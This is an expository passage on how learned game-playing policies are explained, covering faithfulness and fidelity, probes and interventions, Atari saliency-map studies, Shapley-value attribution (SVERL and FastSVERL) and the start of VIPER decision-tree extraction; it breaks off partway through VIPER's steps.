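# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies in games: what an explanation of a learned strategy can and cannot show

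## What it means to explain a game-playing policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Games suit the method because they have fixed rules and a clear result, and researchers have used it to build strong players of backgammon, chess, Go, poker, StarCraft and Atari video games. Training usually produces a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that no person set by hand.

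Nobody writes down the reasons for a learned policy's moves, and reading its weights does not reveal them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the situation to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly but still does not understand the system they make up. Anyone explaining a move has to construct the explanation and then show that it is correct. What counts as correct depends on what the person asking "why this move?" wants to know.

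### States, actions, rewards and policies

A state is a full description of the situation in a game. In chess, it includes the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts that depend on earlier moves, such as whether a player may still castle. An action is a legal move. A reward is a number that the program receives. In board games it usually comes only at the end, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, or −1 for a loss. Card players see only part of the state, so a poker program has to choose its action based on what it can observe.

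A policy, usually written π, is a rule that maps situations to actions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which returns one action for each state, from a stochastic policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A value function estimates future reward. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward a program can expect from state s onward if it follows π, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows π.

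The π in those symbols means that a value describes how games tend to end when play follows the policy π, which may differ from how they would end under perfect play. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a computer can work backward from the final positions and store the exact value of every state in a table. Chess and Go have far too many states for that, so programs use a neural network to approximate the policy, the value function, or both.

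### Self-play, search and the move on the board

In self-play, a program learns from games against copies of itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, starting from random moves and using no human games. Its single network takes a board position and returns a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a number, v, that estimates the chance of winning.

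AlphaGo Zero does not simply play the move with the highest probability in **p**. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure outside the network that explores possible continuations (1,600 simulated lines per move in the first training run). Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of continuations. At every step it takes the move a that maximises the following quantity, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes it out:

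$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here P(s,a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions the search reached through it, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high network probability and few visits. As a move's visits increase, this term shrinks and Q(s,a) has more influence on the choice. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the search, the program picks its move according to the visit counts.

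After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's weights so that **p** comes closer to the proportions of visits in the search and v comes closer to the actual result of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied the same method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

An engine of this kind has two policies, the network's own output and the distribution produced by the search, and they can differ greatly in strength. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, while the full program reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a smaller gap for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of similar design, which scored 2,292 with the policy output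 alone and 2,858 with 400 search simulations.

Analysing the network explains why it produced **p**. If the search then chose a different move from the one the network favoured, part of the explanation lies in the search tree, in some continuation that evaluated badly after the tenth or the hundredth visit. That part is comparatively easy to recover, since the search is ordinary code and a programmer can log every step, but the network's evaluations of the positions in the tree remain as opaque as before.

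### Three answers to "why rock?"

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple enough game to show that asking why a policy chose an action can mean several things. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and a tie scores 0. Suppose a network receives the opponent's previous throw as input but always returns a probability of one third for each action. The program samples an action from these probabilities and throws rock.

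One answer describes what the network computed. It processed the input through its layers and produced three equal scores, which a standard formula converted into three equal probabilities. A random number generator then selected rock. An account of the network can explain why the probabilities were equal, but not why rock was selected over paper on this occasion.

Another way to explain the move is to show why it is good, which does not depend on the network. If the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $q_R$, $q_P$ and $q_S$, then rock earns $q_S - q_P$ on average, paper earns $q_R - q_S$, and scissors earns $q_P - q_R$. Against an opponent who throws scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, rock is the best choice and earns 0.25 per round on average. Against an opponent who throws all three equally often, every move earns zero on average,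 so rock is good only in the weak sense that no alternative is better.

The remaining answer concerns the whole strategy. A mixed strategy is a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities; one third each is an example. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches it with the stochastic policy of reinforcement learning: both are probability distributions over a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Write $u_i$ for player i's expected payoff, $\pi_i^*$ for that player's equilibrium strategy and $\pi_{-i}^*$ for the strategies of everyone else. Then

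$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative strategy } \pi_i .$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the inequality holds when both players mix evenly, because every alternative also earns zero. Players are indifferent in this way in mixed equilibria generally. Always throwing rock also earns zero against an even mixer, but it belongs to no equilibrium, since the opponent would gain by switching to paper and winning every round. Two strategies can therefore do equally well against the same opponent even though only one of them belongs to an equilibrium, and a single throw of rock could come from either.

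Self-play does not guarantee an equilibrium, so showing that a learned strategy belongs to one requires checking it against the payoffs, however the program was trained. Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner can properly treat the other player as a fixed part of its environment only while that player keeps the same strategy, and in self-play both players keep changing. *GARIP* (2026) ran plain self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps and ended with an exploitability of 1.999, where the maximum is 2. Exploitability measures how much best-responding opponents can win beyond the value of the game, summed here over both players with payoffs of 1 and −1. The method that *GARIP* proposes reduced it to 0.0003. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025), two networks with five adjustable numbers each did approach the even mixture, but with a different training rule and an extra term in the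 objective.

Philosophers of science use the term "explanandum" for what a why-question is about, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies it to explanations of AI systems. In the example, the explanandum is first a network's output, then a throw, then a pair of strategies. Evidence for an answer about one of these is not evidence for an answer about the others. An engineer can trace every multiplication in the network without learning that the even mixture it produces is an equilibrium strategy, which a mathematician can prove without examining the network.

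### Faithfulness, and what people mistake for it

Faithfulness applies to the first of these answers, the claim about what the network computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a game-playing policy is the computation that produced the action. The definition doesn't require that computation to be good, so a faithful explanation of a blunder describes how the network arrived at a bad move. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that a perfectly faithful explanation can describe a model that is wrong about its subject.

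Fidelity is a narrower and more measurable property. Researchers often fit a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree, to imitate a policy, and then count how often the two agree. *ReShap* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\},$$

which is the share of states in a test set S where both pick the same action. The formula presumes that each policy returns a single action. Two programs that both mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors, each with its own random draws, would agree only a third of the time although their policies are identical, so for mixed strategies one has to compare the probabilities instead.

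An explanation with perfect fidelity matches every output of a policy, but it can still misdescribe how the network computes those outputs. For example, two rock-paper-scissors networks could both give each throw a probability of one third. Network A stores the opponent's previous throw in an early layer but gives it zero weight in later layers. Network B uses the previous throw to forecast the next one, then sends the forecast to its last layer along two routes whose contributions cancel exactly. The rule "ignore the last throw and mix evenly" reproduces the outputs of both networks, but it misdescribes B, which uses the last throw to make its forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating fidelity as a test of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. A and B are a counterexample because they make the same predictions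 through different computations.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The system highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because nonsensical highlights alert them to wrong answers, even though every highlight is false as a statement about the model. So neither readers' approval nor users' better performance is evidence of faithfulness. A chess master's approval of an explanation has the same limitation. The master can judge whether the stated reason is a good reason for the move, but that doesn't show that the network used it.

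An explanation can also be useful for predicting what the policy will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures this usefulness in language models by asking a second model to predict the first one's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the first model's explanation. Explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction, and 5 to 15 percent of them misled every predictor. Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict. The principle is sensible, but an explanation that helps an observer predict is not necessarily faithful. "It mixes evenly" gives the best possible forecast of both A and B but describes the inner workings of only one. A complete and accurate account of either network, meanwhile,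 would not help anyone guess the next throw.

It also matters which model's action people are predicting. In a study in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning looked at situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, and inferred which action the tree would choose. Such a test measures how readable the tree is and does not involve the original network.

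The literature uses the terms "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them as one metric, measured by removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and seeing how far the agent's performance falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares eight criteria and attributes their differences mostly to the different ways they fill in an incomplete shared idea. A faithfulness score therefore means little to readers who don't know which test produced it.

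### Judging from outside and from inside

Tests of an explanation check either behavioural or mechanistic faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it fits what the policy visibly does, which an observer can judge from outputs. It is mechanistically faithful if the steps it names cause the action, and checking this requires intervening on those steps. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a driving system that writes out its reasoning before it steers. If the text governs the steering, then overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn. The text must also agree with the steering, but agreement is not enough to show that the text governs it, because the system may compute the steering separately from the text.

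Editing the input is an intermediate case. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a tool that changes one thing in a game state and runs the policy again, which directly tests a claim such as "it fled because the enemy was near". The result is reliable for that state and that edit, provided that the edited state could really occur. But the tool changes only the input, and no change of input could distinguish network A from network B.

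Mechanistic faithfulness comes in degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's closely related idea, explanatory faithfulness, is the degree to which the intermediate values an explanation predicts match the network's actual values over a given set of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that an explanation can be faithful on one range of inputs and fail on another. For example, an explanation of a chess policy may be faithful in ordinary openings but not in a strange endgame.

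### Probes and interventions

The intermediate values are activations, the numbers each layer of a network passes to the next. Researchers commonly work with them in four ways.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from the activations at one layer of a network. If it succeeds on new positions, that layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract. A probe for the opponent's previous throw would succeed on network A, even though the network never uses that information.

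Activation patching replaces an activation in a network with one from the same network on a different input, then measures how the output changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this method to Leela Chess Zero, using altered board positions as the different inputs. A change in the output shows that later layers use information in the activation.

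Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If play gets worse, the network depended on that component in the positions tested, though the test does not show what the component represented. If the component's contribution is never zero in normal play, some of the decline comes from the test itself.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour. If adding a vector for "the opponent is about to throw paper" makes scissors more likely, that direction in the activations can cause the behaviour. A separate test is needed to show whether the network relies on it in ordinary play.

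A probe shows that a network contains information, and an intervention shows that the network uses it. A probe finds the previous throw in both network A and network B. Patching the stored throw in A changes nothing. Patching the forecast on only one of B's two routes stops the routes from cancelling, so the three probabilities are no longer equal. This exposes a mechanism that a researcher could not have found by watching B play. Patching both routes at once leaves each probability at one third, and a researcher who tried only that would wrongly conclude that B doesn't use its forecast. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in real networks. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites findings that scores from such interventions depend heavily on which altered inputs the researcher substitutes and how the researcher measures the change.

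## Atari: which parts of the screen drove the action

The simplest way to intervene on a game-playing network is to change its input and run it again. Atari 2600 video games suit this approach because the input is the screen. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock bricks out of a wall. A network that learns the game from pixels receives no list of objects, so a researcher who wants to know whether the ball influenced a move has to work out which pixels affected that move.

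A saliency map is a coloured overlay on the screen that shows how strongly each region influenced the network's output. It is a form of attribution, a class of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Because the maps are easy to read, they are also easy to overinterpret.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular way to make these maps. The networks it studies output a policy (the "actor") and a value function (the "critic"), and they have a memory that carries information from one frame to the next.

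Greydanus and colleagues made their maps by blurring the screen. Earlier maps relied on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The team found those maps hard to interpret, because the pixel changes that gradients highlight often correspond to nothing that could happen in the game. They also decided against covering part of the screen with a grey square, because the square adds new edges and colour.

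The method starts by picking a location (i, j) in the current frame $I_t$ and mixing the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

$$I'_t = I_t + M \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

Here $I'_t$ is the altered frame, $B_t$ is the blurred copy, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that peaks at (i, j) and fades with distance, so the new frame is blurred around that point and almost unchanged elsewhere. If the ball is there, the blur gives the network less information about the ball's exact position.

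The next step is to run the network on the altered frame, with all earlier frames left as they were, and compare the results. The comparison uses the logits, written $\pi_u$, which are the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues compute each score by squaring the change in each action's logit, adding up the squares and halving the total. They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 runs for an 80-by-80 frame, and then stretch the grid of scores to cover the full screen. A second map uses the change in the critic's value estimate instead of the logits.

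The researchers tested the method on networks they had trained to rely on certain pixels. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move a strong expert network would most likely make, and trained networks to predict the expert's moves. Control networks received random hints. All the networks reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. This is good evidence that the method can find an important region, though a fixed strip of pixels that encodes the expert's likely move is an easy region to find.

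The maps also helped non-experts. Thirty-one students watched videos of a hint-reading network and a control network playing Breakout, and 35.5 percent judged the control's strategy more robust. After they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1 percent did.

### From a bright patch to a story about strategy

Greydanus and colleagues then interpreted networks whose strategies they had not designed in advance. Their Pong network beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had guessed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high, but the saliency maps suggested a different strategy. While the network lined up the shot, saliency was concentrated on its own paddle, with very little on the ball. They concluded that the network was exploiting the deterministic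 movement of the ball and opponent, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

That may be true, but the map alone can't establish it. The blur affects only the current frame, so a network with a memory can still use the ball's position and direction from earlier frames. The ball can therefore score low even if the network relies on it heavily. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that memory matters and tested it separately by shrinking the memory values by 1 percent. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, although they noted that any disturbance might have a large effect at that moment.

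The formula can also give a high saliency score to a patch that has no effect on the action, because adding the same amount to every logit raises the score but leaves the action probabilities unchanged. In an invented example, a network has three actions with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Blurring one patch lowers the first logit to 1, which cuts the first action's probability from 0.67 to 0.42 and gives a score of 0.5. Blurring another patch lowers all three logits by 1, which changes no probabilities but gives a score of 1.5, so this patch appears brighter than the first.

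### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using saliency maps. Among 90 papers that cited the main methods, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 claims in total. All 46 claims relied on the assumption that a bright region indicates what the agent is focusing on. Forty of them, or 87 percent, also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional evidence. Eight of the claims were by Greydanus and colleagues, and none of those eight was supported by an experiment.

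Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would count against this. Another was that an agent in the racing game Enduro was celebrating early, based on saliency moving from the cars to the mileage counter. By contrast, Annasamy and Sycara tested their suspicion that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet beside a route from training, and the agent went past without collecting it.

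Atrey and colleagues propose a template for making claims testable, in which a set of concepts X is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a representation R, which results in behaviour B. Applied to Breakout, the familiar explanation of "tunnelling" is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel through the wall and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, the tunnel should remain salient when it is elsewhere in the wall.

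Testing the prediction requires changing the game itself. Blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could never generate, and a network's output on such images may mean little. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set every object's position and then draws the resulting screen. They distinguish edits that preserve the concept in question, such as reflecting the screen across a line of symmetry, from "fat-hand" edits that accidentally change something else important. They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, and made gradient, blur and object-masking maps for each.

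In Breakout, researchers shifted the wall sideways so that the tunnel moved with it. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The agent may not have learned a general rule of aiming at tunnels, and the map is no evidence that it had. The map could still be right about the original screen, because a faithful map of a network that had learned about tunnels in only one place would show the same uneven pattern.

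Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number at similar intervals;
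- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They averaged 50 runs of each over the first 1,000 time steps. Every change reduced the agent's reward, by differing amounts, while saliency on the score stayed close to its original pattern over time. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was weak, ranging from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix, all but one are significant.

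This experiment supports part of the original claim. Play got worse when only the displayed score changed, so the network did use the score, as the map suggested. But the score's brightness on the map didn't show how the network used it or which changes would hurt play the most.

The last claim was that enemies become salient as they approach because the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. With object masking, the relation was weak and its direction differed between enemies. They then moved the enemies closer and farther away and found slopes near zero for all five. The results from the blur maps are less clear-cut than their summary of "no correlation" implies. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were nearer, with correlations between −0.19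 and −0.32. When the enemies were moved, only one still showed a statistically significant effect, with a correlation of −0.126. Most of the pattern therefore seems to have come from other things that change as an enemy approaches.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, fairly object that when a claim fails, the procedure can't show whether the map misrepresented the network or a person misread the map. Separating the two requires testing the maps without human interpretation.

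### Scoring the maps themselves

Huber and colleagues compared five methods on networks trained to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. These are deep Q-networks, which output an estimated action value for every action and play the action with the highest one. All five methods change parts of the screen and measure the effect:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a patch of solid colour across the screen and records the drop in the chosen action's value.
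- Noise Sensitivity is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results.
- LIME divides the screen into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which segments remain.
- SARFA gives a high score to regions that change the chosen action's probability without much disturbing the balance among the other actions.

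Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should change drastically. Most maps did, but the Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the choice of action, became random. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the scoring formula, which adds up changes across all actions. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, while replacing the blur with black made hardly any difference.

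The second test starts from an entirely black screen or one filled with random noise. It uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the screen, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the network after each step. If the ranking is right, the output for the original action should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues call this property fidelity. In this report's terms, the test measures behavioural faithfulness, because it compares the map with the network's outputs and uses no surrogate.

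They measured two outputs. The action value reflects how good the whole situation is as well as how good the action is, so they used it to test whether a map captures the state value. The advantage is the action value minus the state value, and it isolates the preference for one action over the others. An earlier version of the benchmark, which Huber and colleagues released in 2021, gives these averages over 1,000 Pac-Man states, including a baseline that ranks the pixels at random:

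| Method | State value, black | State value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC segments) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity does far better than the random ranking when the test uses black but worse when it uses noise, because the method itself covers the screen with black patches. With grey patches, its score on the state value with noise rose to 2.98, and its results on the black tests fell to about the level of the random ranking. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random ranking beat all the methods at capturing the advantage under noise. Huber and colleagues got these poor results even after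 tuning each method to do well on this test.

The results also depend on which output a researcher wants to explain. SARFA did best on the advantage in the black tests for Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, while Occlusion Sensitivity did well on the state value. Every other method regularly highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected did. A high score suggests that the game is going well, but it may be irrelevant to whether to turn left. A question about what the network was responding to therefore needs to specify both the output and the kind of missing information.

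### Sharing credit among features

Shapley values are a more formal way to divide an output among features, and a researcher who uses them must make both choices explicit. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to share a group's payoff among its members. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament of 100 seats. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has two, and a vote needs a simple majority to pass. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in size.

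Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. The "players" are now the features of a state s, such as the contents of each square on a board, and the payoff is the probability that the policy takes action a. Let F be the set of all features, and let $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ be the probability of the action when only the features in a subset C are known. The credit for feature i is

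$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Big(\tilde\pi_s^a(C \cup \{i\}) - \tilde\pi_s^a(C)\Big)$$

The formula gives feature i the average change in the action's probability when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one by one. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four fairness conditions. The credits must add up to the full change in probability, features that always make the same difference must get equal credit, and a feature that never makes a difference must get none. The credits for a weighted mixture of policies must also be the same weighted mixture of the credits for each policy.

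The formula leaves open how a policy would act if some features were unknown, since a trained network always receives a complete input. Beechey and colleagues consider training a new policy without the missing features, but that policy would be solving a different problem. They also consider putting a special placeholder in the input, but the network has never learned that the placeholder means "unknown". Black patches on an Atari screen have this same defect. Their own definition uses an average:

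$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $s_C$ denotes the values of the known features, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s'$ out of its total time in states with those values. To make a feature unknown, the method averages the policy's action probabilities over every visited state that matches on the known features. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, this average is closest to the original policy in mean squared error.

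### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL applies the same formula to three quantities. To explain behaviour, it divides up the probability of an action. To explain an outcome, it divides up the reward the agent can expect from a state, where missing information matters only by changing how the agent acts there. To explain a prediction, it divides up an estimate of that reward, whether or not the information affects what the agent does.

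Beechey and colleagues use a self-driving car that follows road signs to show the difference. At the first junction, the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right, though a left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. At the second, the sign reads "left, 2 miles", and a right turn would take the car off the map. The car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for arriving, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

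At the first junction, the behaviour explanation gives direction and distance 0.25 each for the right turn, because knowing either one raises the probability of that turn from 0.5 to 1. The outcome explanation gives both features zero, since the car collects 8 points whichever way it turns. At the second junction, a car that chose at random would collect 4 points on average instead of 9, and the outcome explanation splits the difference equally, giving each feature 2.5. The prediction explanation starts from 8.5, the average over the two junctions. Each feature gets −0.25 at the first junction because it shows that the car still has far to go.

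The three can even differ in sign. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code is AB and the agent's first guess is AA. It learns that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possibilities, and it guesses BA next. The clue gets large positive credit for the agent's behaviour and for the outcome, because it narrows the choice of codes. It gets large negative credit for the prediction, because a clue of zero would have identified the code at once and led to a better expected result.

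An outcome explanation comes closer than a saliency map to showing why a move is good, because it measures how much reward the policy gains from the information. That gain depends on the particular policy, so a weak policy may gain little from a feature that a strong player would find decisive.

### What FastSVERL approximates

The exact calculation needs the action's probability for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues describe their Minesweeper example, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, as the limit of what is feasible. The Atari networks that Huber and colleagues tested take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

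Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values. In their method, FastSVERL, one network receives a state with some features hidden and is trained to predict the full policy's action probability. Different states can look the same once features are hidden, so the best the network can learn is the average probability across those states, which is the quantity SVERL's definition requires. A second network learns to output the Shapley values directly. Explaining outcomes requires another network to estimate the reward for each set of hidden features.

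Beechey and Şimşek could check the accuracy of their estimates only where exact values are available. In a Mastermind game with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour estimates, the outcome estimates and the outcome Shapley values. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, so falling below that threshold does not guarantee much precision for an attribution of 0.2. Errors in the first network carried over into the later ones. Training the Shapley network on single sampled states, without the first network, avoided this problem and halved the training time.

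They also ran FastSVERL on Mastermind games with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training reliably stabilized after roughly a million updates per network, and larger games did not need more updates. For these games they report only the training loss, which they say does not measure accuracy. A low loss for the second network means that it has learned to explain the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

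### Credit for a feature the network ignores

A further difficulty affects even exact Shapley values, so more computing power would not remove it. In an invented example, a shooting game has two features, one recording whether an enemy is overhead and the other whether a warning lamp is lit. In half the states the agent visits, there is an enemy and the lamp is lit, and in the other half there is neither. The policy network uses only the enemy feature, firing with probability 0.9 if there is an enemy and 0.1 if there isn't.

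Suppose an enemy appears, the lamp lights up and the agent fires. SVERL defines a probability of firing for each subset of known features. With neither feature known, it is the average over all visited states, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With the enemy, the lamp or both known, it is 0.9, because all three cases match the same visited states, those with an enemy and a lit lamp.

There are two orders in which to reveal two features, so each feature's credit is the average of two changes:

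$$\phi_{\text{enemy}} = \phi_{\text{lamp}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9-0.5) + (0.9-0.9)\big] = 0.2$$

The lamp gets half the credit although the network never uses it. The rule that a feature gets no credit if it makes no difference still holds, because it applies to the averaged probabilities, and the lamp changes those. Someone who knows only that the lamp is lit can predict the shot. The value of 0.2 correctly measures how informative the lamp is about the policy's action, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network used the lamp.

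A second network could read both features, firing with probability 0.1 when both are absent and 0.4 more for each one present. It would act exactly like the first network in every visited state. SVERL's definition uses a policy's outputs only in states that the agent visits, so it gives both networks the same credits and cannot distinguish any two networks that agree in those states.

Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that can. It keeps the known features fixed and fills in the unknown ones with values from randomly chosen visited states, ignoring any connection between the two groups. For the network that reads only the enemy feature, the two definitions compare as follows:

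| Features known | Average over matching states | Unknown values filled in at random |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Enemy only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lamp only | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Credit for enemy** | **0.2** | **0.4** |
| **Credit for lamp** | **0.2** | **0** |

Random filling correctly gives the lamp no credit. For the network that reads both features, it gives each of them 0.2, so it also distinguishes the two networks. But it runs the policy on combinations that never occur in play, such as a lit lamp with no enemy. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first definition because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. They add that trained networks usually make at least some use of every input, so a completely ignored feature is rare outside contrived examples. That answers the objection about ignored features, but a network that relied heavily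 on the enemy and only slightly on the lamp could still get equal credits for the two under the first definition.

The same choice arises in the Atari work. Blurring the lamp while leaving the enemy visible would not change the first network's output, so a saliency map would correctly not highlight the lamp, but this test uses a screen that the game never produces. Atrey and colleagues avoided impossible screens by editing the game state, which works when the rules allow one feature to change without the other. Even then, distinguishing two networks that respond identically to every screen requires intervening inside them, for example with activation patching.

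## Pong and chess: decision trees and programs fitted to a policy

Saliency maps and Shapley values explain one action at a time, whereas a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy, describes the whole policy in a form that a person can read or a computer can check. The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state. In Pong, one question might be whether the ball is higher than the paddle, and the answer leads to another question or to an action.

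### How VIPER grows a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, a method for fitting such trees, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted a player whose behaviour a computer could verify, and used a trained network as its teacher.

The obvious approach is to record the network's games and train the tree to copy its moves. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network never reaches in its own games, so the tree has no example to follow there. VIPER therefore collects examples from the tree's games:

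1. Play a batch of games, using the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states.
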